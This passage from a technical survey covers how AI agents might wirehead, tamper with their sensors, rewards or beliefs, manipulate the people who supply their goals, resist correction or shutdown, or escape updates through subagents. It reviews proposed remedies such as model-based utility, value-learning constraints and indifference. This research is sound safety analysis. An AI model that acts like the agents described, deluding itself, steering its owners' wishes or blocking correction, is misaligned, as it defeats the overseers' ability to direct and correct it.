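Unlike $g$, Dewey's well-designed $U$ also takes the actions as input, and these include the box's program. Suppose the cleaning robot receives ten pictures of a bare floor. $U$ can give a lower value to the history in which the robot programmed the box to output those pictures than to the one in which it swept the floor, whereas $g$ must value both equally. But $U$ must also use the actions to work out what the floor was like, which the function that counted clean pictures did not do.

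### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard proposed a way to build such a function in *Model-based Utility Functions*, drawing on his concern for his dogs. He couldn't see them, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he couldn't hear them. He judged from this mental model that they were reasonably happy. Since he cared about the dogs themselves, he had a reason to avoid any delusion that would stop him from knowing how they were.

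Hibbard's agent likewise computes utility in two steps. It first infers a model of its environment from the interaction history, choosing the program

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q\;P(h\mid q)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ produces the observations in $h$ in response to the agent's actions, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Hibbard's agent keeps only the best program, which may include random choices, whereas AIXI keeps a mixture of many programs.

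Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 produces this sequence with probability $0.8\times0.2\times0.8=0.128$. A program that simulates a fair coin produces it with probability 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, its weight is twice as large, so the agent chooses it. After 100 observations, 80 of them 1, the agent would choose the 0.8 program even if it were 27 bits longer than the coin program.

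In the second step, the agent calculates utility from the chosen model $q$:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Each $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, such as which parts of the floor were dirty in each cycle. The formula averages over these histories, as Hay's does. The new difficulty is that Hibbard's agent learns its model, so the designers write the utility function without knowing which variables the model will contain.

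The designers therefore write a specification, and the agent looks for a matching structure in its model. One of Hibbard's examples is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The specification might identify John Smith by his name, address and some photographs. During training, the agent follows a different utility function that motivates it to learn about its environment. It then switches to the specified one. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. Designers who know nothing about the environment cannot write a specification, but Hibbard expects people to know enough about the physical world to do so.

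### A coin behind the sensor

One of the two examples in *Model-based Utility Functions* has a hidden bit $s$. A fair coin toss sets $s$ every fourth step, and $s$ stays the same between tosses. The agent observes $s$ unless it switches on a delusion box, which replaces the observation with a bit the agent chooses. The agent receives a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value of $s$.

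The agent first has to learn that $s$ and its observation are different things. If it switches the box on for a step or two and then off again, the observation returns to its earlier value. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for it. The agent then matches the specification's phrase "the environment variable that is observed" to $s$.

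With the box off, the agent guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is $(1+1+1+0.5)/4=0.875$. With the box always on, it can't see the results of the coin tosses and its average falls to 0.5, so it has a reason to keep the box off. If the utility function had compared the guess with the observation instead of with $s$, the agent could have made every observation match its guess and received 1 on every step.

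The agent avoids the box only because it needs information. If it kept count, it could look at each new value once and then switch the box on for the next three steps without losing utility. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer has a reason to value observations. In his other example, a regular sequence has a 1% chance of breaking at every step, which gives the agent a reason to keep observing. Indifference to observations does no harm while the model is accurate, but an agent that has blinded itself cannot find out that its model is wrong.

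Hibbard later argued that the delusion box is a natural way to extend wireheading to agents without a reward signal. On that view, agents with model-based utility avoid wireheading. He again appealed to his own motives, saying that he avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because his world model predicts that he would stop valuing his health and the people close to him. This example better illustrates why an agent would refuse to rewrite its utility function than why it would avoid a delusion box, which falsifies the agent's evidence without changing its values.

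### When the state includes the sensor

Hibbard gave two examples but did not prove his claim for a broad class of agents. In an appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter give a simple general version of the argument. They divide the state of the world into two parts, $s=(\check s,d)$. The delusion $d$ is whatever the agent's sensors do to the incoming reward signal, and the inner state $\check s$ is everything else, including the floor. A utility function is inner-state-based if its value depends only on $\check s$.

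Let $P(\check s,d\mid a)$ be the probability that the agent assigns to a state if it takes action $a$. Theorem 22 shows that, for an inner-state-based function, the value of the action is

$$V_u(a)=\sum_{\check s}u(\check s)\sum_{d}P(\check s,d\mid a)=\sum_{\check s}u(\check s)\,P(\check s\mid a)$$

The delusion drops out because $u$ has the same value for every $d$. Taping a photograph over the lens is therefore worth exactly as much as its effect on the floor, and the agent has no direct incentive to do it. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent has a reason to avoid delusion. In this model the agent acts once and receives one reward, so it has no later decisions that require accurate observations. Hibbard's agent does. He told Everitt and Hutter that his functions differ in spirit from theirs, but they think a similar argument applies to both.

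Their Example 23 shows why a utility function over states is not enough. Let $u'$ be a function that generates the honest reward, and define

$$u^{\text{RL}}(s)=d\,(u'(s))$$

This function gives each state the reward that the agent would receive after any tampering. For the cleaning robot, it compares with an inner-state-based function as follows:

| State of the world | Inner-state-based utility | Utility in Example 23 |
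|---|---|---|
| Clean floor, honest sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Dirty floor, honest sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Clean floor, sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dirty floor, sensor stuck at 1 | 0 | **1** |

The example breaks the assumption that utility does not depend on the delusion, and it does so even if the agent's world model is perfect. A sensor stuck at 1 is as much a part of the world as a clean floor, so a perfect model would include both. Everitt and Hutter compare the choice facing agents to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a device that gives its user pleasant delusions but leaves them useless to the real world. They expect a reward maximiser to enter the machine and a utility agent to refuse. The agent in Example 23 would enter, even though its utility function takes states of the world as input.

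Everitt and Hutter also prove an approximate version of the theorem. If changing only the delusion alters the utility by at most $\epsilon$, the value of an action differs by at most $\epsilon$ from what it would be if the sensors were accurate. The agent would therefore sacrifice at most $\epsilon$ of expected utility to delude itself. Whether this loss is small depends on the task. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and a utility of 0.001 for each crumb removed, the robot might leave up to ten crumbs on the floor.

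They suggest that a designer could construct such functions by writing the state as a string of bits, giving a value to every short window of the string, and adding up the values. If the delusion occupies 100 adjacent bits of a million-bit string and each window has 20 bits, only 119 windows overlap the delusion. The suggestion relies on people caring roughly equally about all parts of the world, which is doubtful for owners who care mainly about one floor.

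### Six places to tamper

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts utility functions by whether they assign value to actions, observations, states of the environment or states inside the agent. Hibbard's utility function should assign value to states of the environment, but the agent has to calculate it from a model stored inside itself. A careless design could assign value to the stored model instead of the environment.

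*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) lists this possibility among six ways to tamper. The paper draws the agent's parts as a graph in which arrows show what influences what. In this analysis, a reward-maximising agent has an incentive to tamper with a part only if that part influences the agent's reward.

| What the agent changes | What the cleaning robot might do | Useful if the reward depends on |
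|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Write a 1 into the register | Any input |
| Reward function | Make the scoring program always return 1 | Any input |
| Observation signal | Replace incoming pictures with pictures of a clean floor | Observations |
| Observation function | Alter the camera software so that every floor looks clean | Observations |
| Belief | Edit the stored world model so that the floor in it is clean | Beliefs |
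| Belief update | Make the updating program treat every picture as evidence of a clean floor | Beliefs |

Majha and colleagues tested the first four by extending Aslanides's grid demonstration. Their agent approximated AIXI by sampling possible futures, and it moved on grids 7 to 20 squares wide. It knew the layout except for the location of a reward dispenser. It received a large penalty for bumping into a wall and a small one for moving. Each version contained a special square that allowed one kind of tampering. Aslanides's original square replaced the reward signal with an enormous number. Of the three new squares, one made every state earn the maximum reward, one replaced all incoming observations with views of dispensers, and one changed the observation function so that every location looked like a dispenser.

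The agent used the special square in all four versions when it planned far enough ahead, although agents with limited computing power did not always find the opportunity. Majha and colleagues report no success rates. Their experiments support the prediction that a reward maximiser will tamper with whatever influences its reward, but they do not test Hibbard's design, because none involves tampering with beliefs.

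The two kinds of belief tampering matter most for model-based utility. Majha and colleagues agree that a robot rewarded for its beliefs would gain nothing by closing its eyes, provided it updates those beliefs sensibly. However, it might find where the belief is stored in memory and replace it with whichever belief brings the most reward. They are unsure whether a robot that updated its beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule would be immune.

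As with a forged history file, whether the robot gains by editing its memory depends on whether the planner scores the predicted contents of that memory. Hibbard's formula instead scores the state of the environment inferred from the predicted history. If the robot edits its memory and sweeps nothing, the predicted history indicates a dirty floor, so the forgery has no value.

Majha and colleagues also define an agent as vulnerable to wireheading if access to its own parts leads it to behave differently from an agent without such access. They admit that this definition may count some desirable behaviour as wireheading. For example, a robot that wiped dust off its lens would be changing its observation function, but its owners would probably want it to do so.

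### Delusion boxes that the model misses

Demski divides the delusion box problem into an easy part, which model-based utility solves, and a hard part. If the agent's model represents the box as a device that falsifies observations, the agent won't plan to enter it. An agent that entered by accident would get no utility from the false observations, as long as it knew what had happened. The hard part is that nobody can give an agent a perfect model of the real world. Demski asks how designers could then guarantee that the agent avoids "generalized delusion boxes", which include situations the agent mistakes for success because its model is faulty.

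Suppose the cleaning robot discovers a floor wax that hides crumbs from its camera, so that every waxed floor looks bare in the pictures. In the simplest model that fits the pictures, wax removes crumbs. A model in which wax hides them takes a few more bits. Hibbard's agent would choose the simpler model and wax the floor, expecting this to remove the crumbs. In the earlier thermostat example, the world model was right about the lamp and only the utility calculation was wrong. The robot uses the same model to predict the world and to calculate utility, so the error affects both.

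Keeping several models would help. Suppose a waxed floor is clean in every cycle if wax removes crumbs, but only 10% of the time if it hides them, and ordinary sweeping keeps the floor clean 80% of the time. The robot could spend one cycle checking under the wax, which would settle the question but add nothing to its utility. Over 100 cycles, its expected totals are:

| Plan | Only the simpler model | Simpler model 90%, rival 10% |
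|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 80 | 80 |
| Wax without checking | **100** | 91 |
| Check, then do what works | 99 | **97** |

A robot that keeps only the simpler model has no reason to check it, whereas the other robot checks because it still considers the rival model possible. Checking works only if the robot's models include the rival and the robot has a way to check, and designers cannot guarantee both for every possible mistake.

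The waxing robot also casts doubt on Majha and colleagues' conjecture that all misalignment is either wireheading or specification gaming, by which they mean exploiting a flaw in the reward function. The robot hasn't corrupted any part of itself, and its utility function may be exactly what its owners want.

### Finding the goal in a new model

Even when the agent's model is accurate, designers still have to find what corresponds to the goal in it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* points out that a utility function has to work with the agent's own representation of the world, which may be opaque to its designers if the agent is a neural network. The representation may also change. Suppose the robot's first model has one variable for each floor tile, clean or dirty, and its utility function counts the clean tiles. A later model makes better predictions by tracking individual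 objects but has no variables for tiles, so the utility function no longer has anything to count. Researchers call this an ontological crisis.

Demski considers a possible remedy in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. The agent learns its world model only by trying to predict well. It separately learns a classifier, a program that decides whether a situation meets the goal, from examples that people have labelled. In Demski's example, a system learns to build bridges. If the classifier judged camera images, the system could satisfy it by playing a video of a bridge being built. Designers could label such videos as failures, but they couldn't foresee every trick. A classifier that judges states of the world model might reject even a new trick because nobody has physically built a bridge.

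When the world model changes, the agent retrains the classifier so that it still gives the right answers on the original examples. The cleaning robot could keep its owners' labelled examples of clean and dirty floors and redescribe them in terms of objects. But those examples cover only the distinctions the owners had in mind. If the new model includes bacteria, the examples may not show whether a floor with no crumbs but many bacteria counts as clean.

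Demski identifies a more serious problem. People supply the labels, so the classifier could learn that "building a bridge" means any recorded situation that people labelled as building a bridge. This hypothesis always fits the examples at least as well as the intended one. If the robot's owners mislabelled one floor out of 200, the intended meaning of "clean" would fit 199 examples and "labelled clean by the owners" would fit all 200. More labelled examples cannot rule out the wrong hypothesis, because people labelled those too. A reader of the essay worried that an AI might learn the category of things that cause people to apply the label, and then create stimuli that would manipulate the labellers.

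Demski tentatively suggests letting people judge the hypotheses by classifying made-up cases, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody evaluates bridge-building. These are bridges under the intended hypothesis but not under the hypothesis about labels. However, people can judge a made-up case only if they understand it, so the system would have to explain its learned model in human terms, which Demski regards as a difficult problem in its own right. If the cleaning robot's model described a floor as millions of particles, the robot would have to translate an imaginary arrangement of particles into something its owners could picture before they could judge whether the floor was clean.

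## Learning the utility function without steering it

Dewey's observation-utility maximiser requires its designers to write down the right utility function. His value learner instead starts with a pool of candidate functions and uses evidence, such as its owner's instructions, to learn which is right. The danger is that the agent may be able to skew this evidence towards a function that is easy to satisfy.

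### A pool of candidates

The designers supply the pool and a rule $P(U\mid h)$, which gives the probability that the function $U$ is the right one after the interaction history $h$. The agent plans as before, except that it values a whole predicted history at

$$\sum_{U}P(U\mid h_m)\,U(h_m)$$

This is the average of the candidate utility functions' scores for the history, weighted by each candidate's probability given that history. Here the candidates are hypotheses, though one can also read them as a set of subagents.

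In a constructed example, a robot has time for one job. Its owner wants either the floors washed or the papers sorted, with equal probability. If the owner wants the floors washed, the robot can achieve a utility of at most 0.6, because some stains won't come out. If the owner wants the papers sorted, it can achieve 1. Doing the wrong job scores 0. If the robot has to guess, it does best by sorting the papers, for an expected utility of 0.5. If it asks first and the owner answers honestly, its expected utility is $0.5\cdot0.6+0.5\cdot1=0.8$.

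The robot sees the benefit of asking only if it uses the probabilities it will have after the answer. By its present even odds, washing the floors is worth 0.3 and sorting the papers 0.5, so asking and then obeying is worth 0.4 on average, which is less than guessing. The post *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same point with a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. By the drone's present odds, both destinations are equally good, so it would not give up even a little utility to find out where the customer is.

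### The footnote

Dewey added in a footnote that an agent cannot purposefully shift the probabilities of the candidates. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, this holds so long as the probability distribution is well behaved. The claim rests on the fact that nobody can expect an observation they haven't made yet to shift their beliefs in a particular direction. An honest answer from the owner will move the probability of "papers" from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, but the average of the two possible results is still 0.5.

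For an action $a$ followed by an observation $o$, probability theory guarantees that

$$\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,P(U\mid a,o)=P(U\mid a)$$

The right-hand side is $P(U\mid a)$, the probability of $U$ given that the agent takes action $a$. It equals the original $P(U)$ only if the agent's choice of action is not evidence about which utility function is right. The laws of probability don't require this independence, so the designers have to build it into the rule.

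Suppose the robot is persuasive enough to get the owner to say "papers" whatever the owner wants. The value of doing so depends on how the rule treats the owner's statement:

| Plan | Rule takes the statement at face value | Rule treats persuasion as no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the papers without asking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask, then do as told | 0.8 | **0.8** |
| Persuade the owner to say "papers", then sort them | **1** | 0.5 |

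Under the face-value rule, the robot can always raise the probability of "papers" to 1 by persuading the owner, so the footnote's claim fails. The rule is consistent with the laws of probability, and it would be sensible if the robot persuaded only owners who wanted their papers sorted. But the robot chooses whether to persuade, and it persuades because sorting papers scores more than washing floors. The owner's wishes have not changed, so by the owner's standard the plan is still worth only 0.5.

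With the other rule, persuading is no better than guessing, so the robot asks. The footnote is therefore right about a value learner whose rule discounts everything the agent did to produce its evidence. Such a rule is hard to write because it has to distinguish persuasion from an ordinary question in a record of sounds and movements.

*Value learners & wireheading* also observes that the weighted average is itself a function of the history. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser whose fixed utility function includes a rule for handling evidence. Dewey's argument against rewriting the function applies to this rule too, even where the rule is mistaken. A robot that foresaw the consequences would block an attempt to correct the face-value rule, like the TI-aware robot with the flawed function.

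According to the post, value learners are also hard to approximate. A real machine might look only ten cycles ahead and judge each plan by the probabilities it will have then. In the next cycle it would again look ten cycles ahead, to a point one cycle later, and might abandon its plan. It therefore has a reason to modify itself so that it looks only nine cycles ahead next time, then eight, and so on.

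### Cake or death

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) studies how an agent's present values can affect which values it learns. An agent that learns by asking questions could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or word its questions to get the answer it wanted. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions.

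In his thought experiment, borrowed from a comedy sketch, an agent doesn't know whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. One candidate utility function awards a point per cake and the other a point per death. The agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths.

In the "naive" version, the agent judges its future actions by its present probabilities. It values asking at 1 and not asking at 1.5, so it kills three people without asking. This is the mistake that stopped the household robot from asking its owner. Armstrong warns that the mistake is easy to make without noticing, and he thinks Dewey's paper mixes the faulty formula with the correct one.

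The "sophisticated" version of the agent uses its future probabilities but has already worked out that people will answer "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay even and it scores 1.5 by causing three deaths, so it avoids asking. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to have somebody confirm that cake was right.

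Armstrong proposes a principle called conservation of expected ethics. For every candidate $U$ and every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(U\mid a)\big]=P(U)$$

where the left-hand side is the average probability that the agent expects to give $U$ after taking the action. An agent that obeys the principle and knows that people will answer "cake" must already be certain that cake is right, so it gains nothing by not asking.

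The principle does not cover statements that mix facts with values. Suppose the agent can produce either three of the easier option or one of the harder, and will find out whether cake or death is easier before it acts. Without asking which is right, it expects to score 1.5, because it will produce three of the easier option and has a 50% chance of being right. If it asks, a reliable person will say that the harder option is right, and it will score only 1, so it prefers not to ask. The agent avoids learning even though the principle is satisfied, since cake and death each still have an average probability of 0.5.

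Armstrong therefore strengthens the requirement so that it holds given any fact $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(U\mid f,a)\big]=P(U\mid f)$$

If killing turns out to be the easier option, the agent must now give it a probability of 0 whether or not it has asked. He did not know how to build an agent that met this condition, and said it might be too strong to be useful. Even an agent that met it would want to learn about values only to make better decisions. If designers added a separate desire to learn its values, the agent might again avoid certain people, such as someone likely to contradict what it had already learned.

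### A constraint on actions

Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* turns a version of Armstrong's principle into a test that an agent can apply to its own actions. The agent takes one action, which leads to a state $s$ of the world, and then receives a reward $r$. It treats the reward as evidence about the right utility function, and it makes two separate predictions about that reward:

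- $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will receive reward $r$ in state $s$, allowing for any tampering with its sensors.
- $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the right utility function gives $s$ the value $r$, according to the agent's beliefs about the candidates.

Without further restrictions, this agent is a reward maximiser. If it assumes that a reward of 1 is the state's true utility, it discards every candidate utility function that does not give the state a value of 1. The average score of the remaining candidates is then 1, whatever the state is like. The agent's expected utility from any action therefore equals the reward it expects from that action.

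In a chess example of this problem, an agent is unsure which of two utility functions is correct. The first, with probability 2/3, gives a lost game a value of −1, and the second, with probability 1/3, gives it a value of 1. Both give a neutral position a value of 0. The agent can do best by losing on purpose and fixing its reward sensor at 1. Only the second function is consistent with a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent becomes certain that the second is correct and scores 1 under it.

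The remedy is to allow only actions for which the two predictions agree:

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

This must hold for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might produce. A lost game with the sensor fixed at 1 fails the test, because the agent is certain to receive a reward of 1 there, while its beliefs about the candidates give that reward a probability of only 1/3. Once the agent considers only permitted actions, its expected beliefs about the candidates cannot change, and the value of an action reduces to

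$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{u}C(u)\,u(s)$$

where $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s$. The reward has dropped out of the formula. Losing is now worth $\tfrac23\cdot(-1)+\tfrac13\cdot1=-\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change a person's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. A self-deluding agent is like someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

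To apply the constraint, designers only need to compare two probabilities. They don't need a list of forbidden actions, and they don't have to work out from the agent's internal representation whether a sensor is accurate. The constraint would rule out persuasion by the household robot, because the robot would be certain to hear "papers" while giving only even odds that the owner wants them sorted. Everitt and Hutter expect their method to extend from rewards to other kinds of evidence, but they have not proved it.

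The method depends on the two predictions agreeing whenever the sensors are accurate. Suppose the robot noticed heaps of paper on the desk and learned to expect the answer "papers" with probability 0.9, while its beliefs about the owner's wishes stayed at 0.5. The constraint would then forbid the robot even to ask an honest question. Everitt and Hutter suggest choosing a few states in which the sensors are known to be accurate, and calculating the probability of each candidate utility function from the rewards predicted there.

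They tested this in a toy model with ten candidate functions and seven possible rewards, where two well-chosen states with accurate sensors were enough. A reward maximiser always picked a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent did not, and under most settings the constraint allowed it only states with accurate sensors. But the model had just 20 states, and the agent could move directly to any of them.

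Everitt and Hutter left open how to extend the theorem to agents that act more than once. Such an agent could not simply maximise the last formula with its latest beliefs in every cycle, because it would then judge the future by its present beliefs and try to avoid learning anything that might make its later selves pursue something else. The constraint also allows some harmless tampering. If the chess agent's sensor were stuck at 0 in the neutral position, where both candidates predict 0, the two predictions would still agree.

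### Rigging and influence

An agent that acts repeatedly may learn its goal while pursuing it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) identify two properties that would keep such an agent from manipulating what it learns. Their reward functions score whole histories, so these are utility functions in the sense used here.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent expects to learn the same reward function, on average, whatever policy it follows. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. In symbols, a process is uninfluenceable if

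$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

where each $\mu$ is a possible environment. The agent's actions affect what evidence it gathers about $\mu$, but not which reward function goes with each environment.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if that is the right career, and becoming a doctor is worth 1.

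If the child knows that the parents agree, asking either one reveals the same fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the parents' answers are independent and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable, because the child cannot make either answer more likely by choosing whom to ask. It is still influenceable, because the choice of parent decides the career whenever they disagree. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask. The household robot with the face-value rule is in the same position.

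An agent with a riggable process may choose an action that is worse than another under every reward function it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother scores one point less than asking the father under either reward function. The child still asks her, because being a banker is then worth 9, while asking the father would lead to being a doctor, worth 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a choice, while a riggable one always does under some relabelling of its reward functions.

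An unriggable process can still lead to very bad behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Either way, "white wins" has a 50% chance of becoming its goal, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule. Armstrong's stronger 2015 condition would exclude this process because, for any given result of the toss, the agent's earlier choice determines which side it wants to win.

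Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same optimal behaviour, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. This result covers the chess process, so the agent would still reverse the rule and lose on purpose under some uninfluenceable process. Uninfluenceability ensures that the agent learns its goal from facts it can't change, but the designers still have to choose the right facts.

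Designers can make any process uninfluenceable by referring to what would have happened without the agent. If they tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody will write in an envelope in an hour's time, the agent can write one itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the function that somebody would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, it learns nothing about the right answer by writing its own message in the envelope.

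The paper tests this on a small grid. The agent can walk north to collect money, which scores 10 if the career is banker, or south to collect a stethoscope, which scores 1 if the career is doctor. The father stands nearby and the mother further away, and every step subtracts 0.1 from the score. The standard agent accepts the answer of the first parent it asks, and treats the two careers as equally likely until then. The counterfactual agent aims for the career the mother would name if asked, and the experimenters also chose her answer as the correct one.

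| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Score by its own standard | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, even odds | Asks the father, then obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
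| Agree, even odds | Asks the father, then obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent takes a detour to hear an answer it already knows. In the second row, it avoids the question for the same reason Armstrong's sophisticated agent does. The third row depends most on the experimenters' choice of standard, because the agent's only mistake is to ask the nearer parent.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to decide much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The household robot could pursue whatever job its owner would have named that morning if nobody had switched it on. But it would still do that job even if the owner changed their mind at noon for good reasons.

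### The hard problem of wireheading

Observation-utility maximisers solve what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading, in which designers already have a program that evaluates outcomes. In the hard problem, outcomes are judged by a person's values, which nobody can write into a program. The agent has to serve the person without gaining a reason to make the person easier to satisfy.

Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking it. An agent that aims to satisfy people could give them the drug because their new preferences would be easy to meet. In the earlier example of persuasion, by contrast, the owner says "papers" but may still want the floors washed. If the robot also changed the owner's wishes, the owner would sincerely want the papers sorted, and the robot would be right to believe it. A better rule for evidence would not help, because none of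 the evidence would be false.

The value of changing what the owner wants then depends on which wishes the utility function refers to. The plan is worth 1 if the function refers to what the owner wants at the end, but 0.5 if it refers to what the owner wanted at the start. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing a design by asking whether the agent would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. Even an agent whose only task is to pick out pictures of the digit 9 can fail this test if people supply the labels.

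This kind of influence may not need a very advanced agent. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already affect their users' emotions to get more "likes".

Fixing the owner's original wishes as the standard removes the incentive to steer them, but people also change their minds for reasons they would endorse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models a person's reward function as something that can change over time and be influenced by an AI. It compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on what a system may do while it tries to improve a person's well-being, such as a limit on how far it may shift their preferences or beliefs. Somebody would still have to decide where to set those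 limits and how to measure a shift.

#### Misreading a person's behaviour

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats a person and an agent as partners in maximising the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The agent uses the person's behaviour as evidence about that function and does not try to maximise its observations. Everitt and Hutter note that methods of this kind are still vulnerable to wireheading in their simplest forms, because an agent that can falsify its evidence may end up with a utility function that is easier to maximise.

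The agent can get stuck even without planning to deceive itself. Suppose a robot works either in a study, where it reads its owner's gestures correctly, or in a dark cellar, where it mistakes the owner's beckoning it out for a wave that means "stay". The owner has no gesture for sending it to the cellar, so nothing they do in the study shows which room they prefer.

If the robot starts with even odds and assumes that a gesture matches the owner's wishes 90% of the time, three misread gestures raise the probability it assigns to the owner wanting it in the cellar to $0.9^3/(0.9^3+0.1^3)$, or about 0.999. From then on, the robot chooses to stay in the cellar, where its evidence is wrong. A drugged or deceived owner could have the same effect on a robot with perfect eyesight.

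Demski and Garrabrant discuss a partial remedy called decoupled feedback, in which information about one state comes from other states. If the owner could tell the robot, while it was in the study, that they disliked having it in the cellar, the robot could correct its mistake. This works less well if the robot misreads the owner in several rooms and the false messages support one another.

#### A copy inside the ideal society

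Some proposals define an AI's goal as whatever an idealised human society would decide after long reflection. No machine could simulate such a society in full, so the AI would have to estimate what the society would decide. Demski considers an AI that deduces that the ideal society would contain an exact copy of the AI, perhaps because the society had simulated the real world to understand what it was deciding about.

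The copy runs the same program in the same situation, so whatever the AI decides, the copy decides too. If the copy could escape the simulation and take control of the society's deliberations, the AI could choose to have it do so and deliver a verdict that was easy to satisfy. The AI would have gained control of the verdict because it did not yet know what its utility function implied, and the answer depended partly on its own decision. It would not have altered its utility function, fed its sensors false data or manipulated any real person.

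### Indifference

Demski replies that the AI should ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its own utility function, and plan as if it could affect only the real world. It would then have no reason to make its copy interfere. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests something similar for value learners: they should predict changes in the utility function with a model that leaves out their own influence on them. The model doesn't have to be accurate, but the post admits that relying on it involves a strange kind of doublethink.

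With such a model, the household robot would expect the owner to say "papers" with probability 0.5, whatever the robot said first. Persuading the owner would be worth 0.8, the same as asking, so the robot would have no reason to do it. The robot would also have no reason to avoid influencing the owner by accident, so if a leading question took a second less to say than a neutral one, it would ask the leading question.

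Armstrong prefers to change the agent's values and leave its beliefs accurate. His method began as a way to stop an AI from protecting itself against an off switch. The shutdown signal passes through a device that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and the designers adjust the utility function so that the AI values being shut down exactly as much as having the signal blocked. The AI still knows that the switch works but gains nothing by disabling it.

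For a change of goal from $u$ to $v$, he uses the kind of compensation described earlier. After the change, the agent's utility is

$$v-\mathbb{E}(v\mid u\to v)+\mathbb{E}(u\mid u\to u)$$

where $u\to v$ means that the signal to change gets through and $u\to u$ that the device blocks it. The last two terms are the compensation. If the household robot is about to receive either job as its new goal, the first two terms come to $1-1=0$ for papers and $0.6-0.6=0$ for floors. It therefore has no reason to steer the owner towards papers.

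The same cancellation removes the robot's reason to ask. Armstrong says designers could add a preference for learning, which would upset the balance, though he thinks they could calculate the effect precisely. Indifference also applies only to the kinds of change the designers have specified.

An indifferent agent will also sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. Suppose the robot is washing floors and knows that the owner will soon tell it to sort the papers. It will mop up a puddle with the papers if that makes the floors cleaner by 0.001. Destroying the papers lowers both $v$ and the expected value of $v$ that the formula subtracts, so the loss cancels out.

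As before, compensation gives the agent no reason to keep its receiver working. Armstrong acknowledges that the agent could also create subagents without a mechanism for updating their values. For example, the robot might build a second machine to help wash the floors, and that machine would keep washing them after the owner told the robot to sort the papers.

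## An agent as a committee of fixed objectives

Armstrong calls the machine that the robot builds to help with the floors a subagent, but researchers also use the word for a part of a single agent. A part is a subagent if it has its own objective, uses it to compare the system's possible plans, and thereby affects what the system does. A subagent is primed if programming, earlier training or instruction fixes its objective before it plans.

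The program that finds dirt in the cleaning robot's pictures is only a module. Its output affects the robot's movements, but it doesn't compare plans, and it would mark the same crumbs even if nothing swept them up. The second machine is an outside subagent because it has its own planner and motors and keeps working when the robot is switched off.

Real systems don't always fit these categories. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, which counts something as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps to predict its behaviour. He is interested in systems that pass this test both as a whole and in their parts, such as a company and its departments, and thinks that no good mathematical theory of them exists yet. In programming tools, "subagent" often means a helper with its own instructions, such as the test runner that Simon Willison describes,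 which runs a program's tests and reports only the failures. A helper like this that only passes on results is closer to a module.

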